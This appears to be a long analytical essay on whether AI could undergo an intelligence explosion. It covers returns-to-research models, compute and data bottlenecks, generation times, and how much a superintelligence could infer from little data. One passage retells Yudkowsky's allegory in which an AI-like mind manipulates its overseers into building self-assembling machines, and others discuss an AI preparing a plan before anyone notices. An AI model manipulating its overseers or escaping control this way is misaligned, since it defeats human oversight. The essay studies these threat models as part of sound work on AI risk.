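In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad collects the arguments against the claim that AI systems will improve at an accelerating rate until they far exceed people. He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that Bostrom and others have supplied little. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, a process with several essential parts can improve only as fast as the slowest part allows, physical limits eventually stop any growth, and large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance. The Hex players, for example, gained the same number of Elo points from each tenfold increase in training.

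Computer chips are a standard example of research getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that keeping up the historical pace of improvement takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and over the same period of about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip density, which makes the growing need for researchers less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion than it sounds.

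So ideas can get harder to find without stopping an explosion. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling in the quality of the technology also doubled the research workforce, then at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for chips, one doubling of research effort would produce five more. That rate somewhat overstates the return to extra labour alone because, as Chan and colleagues note, it is based on research spending, which includes equipment as well as people. A better chip also does not give chip designers more researchers. For AI, we need to measure how many doublings of quality come from each doubling of research labour.

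### A model of the feedback loop

This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. Chan and colleagues derive its importance from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress increases with more labour. Doubling the labour multiplies progress by $2^\lambda$, which is less than double if $\lambda$ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When $\beta$ is above zero, each further percentage gain in $A$ takes more labour than the last.

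Today $E$ depends largely on how many people a company can hire. After full automation, it depends on $A$. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Software that trains more efficiently yields more capable researchers instead, and Chan and colleagues assume, while calling the assumption questionable, that this is worth a proportional increase in number. In both cases $E = kA$, where $k$ is now just a constant. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

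$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c = k^\lambda$. The growth rate rises as $A$ rises if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) for the value of *r*. Its central estimates, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies wholly above 1.

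Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and so an *r* of about 1.39. They start from today's pace, at which better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before:

$$4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + \dots$$

After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

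The result is very sensitive to *r*. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping $\beta$ at 1.01.

| *r* | Length of second doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 5.4 months | never |
| 1 | 4.5 months | never |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 9 months |

These times count from the day AI systems can do all of the research, which may be years away. But the calculation leaves out any sudden jump on that day, when a company with thousands of researchers would gain millions more.

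The input $\lambda$ = 1.40 is also oddly high, since it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Most economists expect $\lambda$ to be at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The estimate may be too high because Ho and Whitfill measure labour by the number of published authors, which may have grown more slowly than the real workforce. If *r* stays at 1.39 but $\lambda$ is 1, progress takes longer to become ten times as fast, about 23 months, but would still be just as hard to keep up with.

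### What could make *r* higher or lower

The most worrying source of error in the figure of 1.39 is that companies were adding computing power very fast during the years the data cover. Some gains that look like better software may have come from more hardware, and others may work only with more hardware. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. If hardware contributed in either way, *r* would be lower than the historical figures suggest in a loop where software improves and the hardware stays the same.

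But most of the estimates leave out important kinds of progress, because they cover the initial training of models but not later training or the software that lets a model use tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, which undervalues gains in capability if adding ordinary researchers cannot make up for the lack of an exceptional one.

Counting authors could make the estimate too high or too low, because it misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas turn out to matter and includes people whose work does not. There is also no agreed way to combine training efficiency with the efficiency of running a finished model, although the second more directly affects how many automated researchers a company can run.

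Economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months. I therefore wouldn't use them to date an explosion. But the evidence puts *r* close to 1, and probably above it, so Thorstad's general point that ideas get harder to find is no longer a sufficient reply.

### Could computing power hold the loop back?

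The model above doesn't include compute, although AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments on scarce chips. If extra thinking can replace some of those experiments, a growing workforce can keep making progress on the same hardware. But if every idea needs a large test run, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They collected data for 2014 to 2024 on employee numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used in training. Their measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use σ per cent more compute per employee, so a high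 σ means that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, well above the threshold of 1 at which compute stops being a hard limit. On this estimate, an explosion needs only an *r* above 1.

The other calculation accounts for the growth of leading models. It assumes that an experiment must be nearly as large as the latest model to be informative, so progress depends on how many experiments of that size a company can afford, and each one has become more expensive. This calculation estimates σ at −0.10. The underlying model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. More efficient software doesn't help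 under this assumption, because it makes experiments and leading models more powerful in the same proportion.

If $\sigma$ is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of experiment matters.

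Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculate compute prices, and another method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, even though σ has gone from above 1 to below it.

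In a middle case, σ equals 1, and compute and labour each contribute a fixed share. If compute's share is two thirds, *r* has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. According to a forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, allowing for compute this way cuts the effective returns by about two thirds, to below 1.

A compute limit need not keep progress slow, however. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Progress would become about 30 times as fast and no faster. If compute and labour have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up is

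$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

which is 32 for a σ of 0.83, about 300 for 0.89, but only 2 for 0.5, and 1, meaning no speed-up, for zero.

Such a burst would fade as ideas got harder to find. With the limit at 32, and with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, software would become 32 times better in about six months, and by then its growth rate would have fallen back to today's. At today's pace, the same improvement would take nearly two years. This bottleneck would prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense, but the six months would still be very difficult for governments.

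Automated researchers might also find ways around the compute limit. Small experiments already predict some results of large ones, and better predictions would let a company learn more from the same chips. Some improvements need no experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed, and say only better data can settle whether useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do.

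AI researchers are also divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

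Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, but their employers raise money by promising more. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts identify common arguments but don't measure how common they are among AI researchers in general.

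### Why the length of each round matters

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of AI software quality takes less time than the last. If the doublings continued forever, they would take about 19 months in total, at which point software quality would be infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, and Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually drop below 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what would have to be true for growth even to head toward that outcome.

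His answer depends on the *generation time*, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the research. Real gains arrive in steps, because people or AI systems have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one.

Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and squares the quality of the software, starting from 2. Over a year, quality rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This is much faster than exponential growth, but quality still can't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount.

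It can do so only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research that doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings can fit into four years if each is enough shorter than the last. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains from them add up to an infinite one. Rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. If they last 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can't be completed by any date.

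Fermi's pile shows how much generation time matters. Its output grew slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were emitted after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the pile had reached the same *k* of 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

For AI, the longest delay is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. By the ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation, software quality doubles in about two weeks. If a new model still took three months to train, each one would have to be 64 times better than the last to keep that pace. If the gains reached the automated researchers only once every three months, with everything else unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 27 months instead of about 17.

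Developers can shorten some rounds by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Ord points out that rounds already range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. But the quick rounds change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can fall to zero.

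He therefore finds it plausible that progress would start at the exponential rate human researchers can sustain, then grow faster than exponentially as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth would settle at a much higher exponential rate, and it would finally level off as improvements run out. Ruling out infinite growth does little to weaken the extinction argument, because infinite growth was never one of its premises. Ord says that AI research running at only ten times its present speed would make a decade of progress in a year.

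His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise from early measurements. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would never become infinite if the pattern continued, though it looks explosive. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the loop, which a few months of measurements cannot establish.

### Where growth would stop

Accelerating progress could still end at a disappointing level. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic events. Below that is the most intelligence that the available matter and energy can support. Silicon chips and neural networks may each stop improving well before physics requires it. Training data may lack the information for some skills. Or the process may stall early because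 of a weakness in the AI that started it.

Chips are still far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. An H100 chip uses roughly $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for one arithmetic operation, enough to erase more than 200 million bits at that minimum. If an operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could in principle become some 200,000 times as efficient, and designs that avoid erasing information might do better.

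The limit for CMOS chips, the kind used today, is much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that these chips could become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors of the time. Going further would require a different technology, and therefore new factories.

Nobody knows how far software can improve on fixed hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes, as an input to its model, that software efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> after AI systems take over the research. The effective compute behind AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate the assumed gain would equal 6 to 16 years of progress.

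Even a millionfold gain could help less than it seems. Ord observes that when $A$ stands for efficiency, the equations describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. A million times as many researchers of the same ability would add only 20 bits to a blind search, and would help little with steps that must happen in order. For AI to pose an extinction-level threat, some of the improvement probably has to be in judgement. Ord thinks the efficiency models may understate what could happen, because AI systems would also work on making their successors smarter, but he thinks no one yet has a real model of growing intelligence.

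### What had happened by autumn 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

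Overall progress has sped up much less than these figures might suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Research also needs more than code, and a company that writes code faster may just end up waiting for chips sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and would not inevitably reach that point.

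Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the acceleration of AI progress *self-sustaining* when AI systems can keep it going with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Two of the nine economists explain in a METR note, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), that they want to know whether the rapid progress of the past five years is likely to accelerate. Chan and colleagues, who draw on the nine economists' paper, conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion in AI progress, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

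That judgement depends on how quickly the remaining work can be automated. If people still have to do a tenth of it at their present speed, progress can become at most ten times as fast, even if machines do the rest instantly. GPT-6 Astra still fails at some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But the share of work that needs people has been shrinking, so a limit based on a fixed tenth is probably too low. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

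A few companies hold much of the missing evidence. Estimating *r* properly would require data on how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, which they do not publish in full. Ord suggests that governments require them to report their generation times. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. If teams with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well as the others, limited compute would do little to slow an intelligence explosion. Millions of automated researchers would need many more chips if those teams made only a tenth as much progress.

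## How much can be worked out from limited data

An AI system that could deduce nearly everything it needed from a few observations could skip most slow experiments, and might finish preparing a plan before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky thinks a mind much better than ours could deduce an astonishing amount from so little. His critics think missing data would stop it much sooner than he expects.

### The alien message

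Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story that makes an argument. It is set on an alternative Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars all over the sky begin to brighten or dim, one each second, timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. Each change gives one bit, and after about seven weeks people have received 4,194,304 bits.

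The message comes with no key, so people look for regularities. It partly repeats every 32 bits and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide. Neighbouring cells are alike, but more so in one direction than in the other, so the grid can't be an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, people have two leading theories, one of which is that the grid shows objects in a world with five dimensions of space. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits that theory. A third, ten years after that, lets physicists correct their equations for how things move in that world.

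The senders turn out to be fairly unintelligent aliens who run the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials, whose contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. The final stage takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the aliens represent us.

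Those figures imply a speed-up of about 60 billion times, compared with the 10,000 times that Yudkowsky and Soares defend for real hardware. So the story is about what a mind could work out from its data with almost unlimited time to think, which no real system will have.

Yudkowsky then turns to real physics. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he writes, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Readers sometimes remember the claim as bolder than this, but he allows that the machine might rank Newton's theory higher, and he doesn't claim that three frames would confirm Einstein's. He adds that it might guess relativity from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

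### Bits and hypotheses

The claim rests on how little data it takes, in principle, to pick out one hypothesis from many. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely hypotheses and one is true. The most informative yes-or-no observation rules out half of them, so a reasoner needs about

$$\log_2 N$$

bits. That is 30 bits for a billion hypotheses and 60 for a billion billion. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and three bytes for each, holds about 7.4 million bits. That is more than a whole grid in the story, and a person who watches an apple fall makes use of almost none of it.

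Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be worked out from data. One more bit can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and data with no connection to a question can't help answer it. But he thinks people wrongly assume that a limit must be low. He gives the example of an exploding star, whose power is limited but still too great for a flame-proof suit to protect you.

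A commenter on the story calculated how much longer an inefficient reasoner takes to find the right hypothesis. If one reasoner rules out half of the remaining hypotheses each day and another rules out a quarter, the first needs 30 days to narrow down a billion hypotheses and the second needs about 72. The second always takes roughly 2.4 times as long, however many hypotheses there are. A reasoner that wastes data can therefore still succeed while more keeps arriving, and efficiency matters most when data are scarce or slow to come.

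Most of the 7.4 million bits in the webcam example contain no information about gravity, an objection that the physicist and blogger titotal raises in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A 400-megapixel camera provides no more information than a toy one if the room is dark and the lens cap is on. Extra frames of the same fall also soon stop helping, because the twenty-first mostly repeats the first twenty.

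### What a falling apple can show

titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a good deal from two or three frames. If the apple turns slightly, the marks near its centre shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a round object in three-dimensional space. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up.

Working out that gravity is an attraction between masses is much harder. titotal's example has two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. Their pull on each other is so weak that in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. The video therefore shows two objects falling side by side with no visible attraction between them. Newton's theory can explain this only if something about 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as an apple is out of view. It might be simpler for the machine to infer that the ground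 pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship example actually supports Yudkowsky's argument a little. Einstein started towards general relativity by noticing that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a machine that took the spaceship seriously would have found the same starting point. But Einstein already had special relativity, which grew out of decades of experiments with electricity, magnetism and light.

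titotal also says that a webcam could not tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, and a rough calculation bears this out. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $r$ are the Earth's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. This is roughly one part in a billion, so the two theories differ by about a nanometre over a fall of one metre. Suppose each frame locates the apple to within a millimetre. Averaging $n$ independent measurements shrinks the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so getting it down to a nanometre takes

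$$\left(\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}}\right)^2 = 10^{12}$$

measurements. At 30 frames a second, that is more than 1,000 years of continuous video.

Even then, the machine would learn nothing about relativity. It isn't given $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, so it has to work out $g$ from the same falling apples. An apple that falls faster by one part in a billion looks the same as an apple on a very slightly heavier planet. Neither more frames of the same kind nor more computation would resolve this ambiguity.

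Other observations do distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The best atomic clocks can now detect that time passes at different rates on two shelves in the same room, as relativity predicts. For each of these tests, physicists had to build instruments or point a telescope at the right part of the sky.

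### Having a theory and knowing that it is true

This shows that the machine could not confirm relativity, but Yudkowsky never said it could. Forming a hypothesis takes much less data than confirming one. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, without using data on falling objects. titotal accepts that a superintelligence might write down Einstein's equations while playing with mathematics, but compares this to a monkey hitting the right keys on a typewriter. titotal's main question is whether the machine would have any reason to prefer those equations to countless others.

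One reader of titotal's essay defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that observations which fit Newton's law of gravity fit Einstein's theory equally well, so they give no reason to favour Newton. The reader added that relativity is hard to calculate with, but its central equation is short, and a mind very familiar with curved spaces might find it as natural as Newton's law. titotal replied that Newton's law is still shorter, and that relativity looks natural only to somebody who knows what Einstein knew about light.

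Another reader objected, more convincingly, that a complete explanation of the video has to include both the laws of physics and the reason they produce these particular pixels. That means describing a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more information than the laws do. The simplest explanation overall might then combine the wrong laws with a simpler story about the camera. titotal had set a trap of this sort by using computer graphics for the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

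A commenter on the original story noted that its humans had more to go on than the flickering stars. They read the message using what they had already learned about space, motion and cause from growing up in a rich world. A machine with only three frames would have no such background. This is the strongest reason to think that Yudkowsky overstated his case.

This is little comfort, though, because nobody is going to build a superintelligence and show it only three frames. Present systems train on a large part of what people have written, including physics textbooks, and titotal agrees that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the example. The argument matters more for questions that the textbooks do not answer.

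A system that is good at forming hypotheses can also choose better observations. If it has 1,000 candidate theories and each experiment rules out half of those remaining, it needs ten experiments, whereas testing the theories one at a time would take about 500 on average. It still needs some experiments, because a plan works only if the theories behind it are true. When several theories fit everything known so far, the planner has to make another observation or gamble.

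### Benthall's argument

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned the shortage of data into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. He reasons that becoming more intelligent in any field partly means predicting it better, so if prediction is hard to improve, intelligence is too. He describes prediction with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$ is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, and $P(H \mid D)$ is its probability after. Benthall finds four ways a system can improve the result. It can do the calculation more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can do it faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but without data it can't tell which prior is better. And it can get better data without any upper limit, but only by interacting with the outside world. He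 concludes that a system that only rewrites its own software will soon stop improving, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

There are real limits on what a system can infer from data, but Benthall does not estimate how far any system is from reaching them. No computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly to every reasonable hypothesis about the world, so all practical systems use rough approximations, which may have a lot of room to improve. Yudkowsky's story illustrates the same possibility.

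Benthall's treatment of the prior is also too strict for real machines. The nearest thing to a prior in a language model is its design and training method, which engineers often change. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The most promising gains came from changes to the models' architecture and training objectives. Engineers learn from evidence when they make such changes, but they can get that evidence by running more programs, without collecting new text.

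The argument works best against an isolated system with fixed hardware. Benthall says that the difficulty of getting more data and hardware depends on the system's surroundings, and that his argument is not decisive. A system with internet access and money is very well placed to get both.

### Chaos

Some questions can't be answered even with excellent data. In a *chaotic* system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days predict less accurately than the historical average for that time of year.

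The time it takes for an error to grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, is called the *Lyapunov time*, written $\tau$ here. If the first measurement is off by $\varepsilon$ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for

$$T = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Measuring a million times more precisely makes $\varepsilon$ a million times smaller, which extends the forecast by $\tau \ln 10^6$, or about 14 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time were one day, the forecast would reach about two weeks further.

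Heninger (2023) analysed a pinball machine in which the ball bounces between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces. Someone who knew the position to within a millimetre could predict about two bounces. Knowing it to within the size of an atom, which is ten million times more precise, would add ten more, and quantum physics rules out doing much better.

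Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, though they say this is unproven. If they are right, even a superintelligence might be unable to steer a person precisely over a long period.

The usual reply is that an agent can choose plans that do not need such forecasts. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a forum copy of the same post, notes that people cope with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes. Pinball is another example, since Heninger admits that professional players do well by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that send it straight back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

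A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that fast reactions can make up for poor prediction. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place by correcting errors before they can grow. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than people would have this advantage wherever it had fast enough sensors and controls.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the objection from chaos would also rule out things people have done, such as flying to the Moon. To rule out a dangerous superintelligence, a critic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and nobody has shown that.

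These replies are right about plans in general, but they limit which plans could work. Steering a chaotic system requires constant contact with it, and people, unlike pinballs, resist being steered. A plan that needs a particular minister to say a particular thing next spring is hopeless for any planner, and ruling out such plans leaves fewer to choose from.

### How much data AI systems need today

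Yudkowsky describes a mind that gets far more out of its data than people do, but language models get far less. *Sample efficiency* is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than language models. He estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much.

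Smaller models need less data than that, but still far more than a child. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a small model scored 74 per cent on a grammar test, where guessing scores about 50, after training on the equivalent of 230 billion words. A 13-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) finds that each further stretch of speech teaches a young child more than the last. Language models did not speed up in this way, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

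Models trained on about as much language as a child hears learn some things better than others. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more of this text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they gained less in understanding meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text.

Comparisons between models and children are rough, because children also see and touch things and talk to people who answer. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) warns that recordings catch only part of what a child experiences. Patel estimates that counting everything the senses take in would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But he points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so the volume of sight or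 sound probably doesn't explain why people need less text than models. He also doubts that evolution makes up the difference, since the human genome is about a thousand times too small to hold the weights of a leading model.

People can also look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own attempts, while a model in its initial training mostly has to learn from the text it is given, as a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out.

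Making models bigger will not close the gap. A formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives a model's average error in predicting text as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When a developer divides its computing power in the best way between size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term completely. The last term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the total any worse, and that would reduce the data needed by a factor of

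$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than a gap of tens of thousands. Prediction error is an imperfect measure of useful ability, and some of his readers suspect that ability could jump once the error is low enough. But under this formula, matching people would require a different way of learning.

Brains show that it is possible to learn from much less data, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that current methods are nowhere near the limit. Automated researchers would have strong reason to look for a way to do it. Until one is found, the inefficiency matters less than it seems to in fields with plenty of data, because a company pays for the training once and every copy of the model has the skill. It matters a great deal where there is little data to learn from, as with a secret military network.

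### The stock of text

Models learn inefficiently from data, and the supply of that data is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public text written by people is around 300 trillion tokens, and projects that models will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. By the upper end of Patel's figures, the largest training runs are already close to that limit. Elon Musk has claimed that human data for AI training are exhausted, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects that description and notes that almost all these models have relied heavily on the public web, which leaves out private messages and most company records.

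Developers can get more out of the same text by using more computing power. *q0* (2026) cites research that found repeating a text up to about four times is nearly as good as having new text, after which the benefit fades. Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), instead trained several models on the same text and combined their predictions, so that some of their separate mistakes cancelled out. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that results keep improving as computing power grows if some of it is used to train extra models to combine in this way. One of its main examples uses only 100 million tokens, and the stock of public text is three million times larger, so the gains at full scale are uncertain.

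Ord listed a lack of training data as one possible limit on AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages will slow an explosion but not prevent it. A more sceptical view is that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most jobs. Automated research might then produce an AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at diplomacy. Both views could hold for a while, because AI companies have plenty of data about AI research and much less about diplomacy.

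### Practising on problems with checkable answers

A system can also make its own training data by practising on problems whose answers a verifier can check, as AlphaZero did with chess and DeepSeek's model did with competition mathematics. This is the clearest exception to Benthall's claim that better data must come from outside the system.

The method depends on the system succeeding now and then. Patel stresses that a model must already have some chance of finding the right answer, and the arithmetic of bits shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a mark of pass or fail carries on average

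$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

AlphaZero stayed near the top of this table because it always played an opponent of exactly its own strength. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts on unsolved Erdős problems were at the bottom. A model trained only on the failing marks from those attempts would have learned almost nothing except that the problems were hard.

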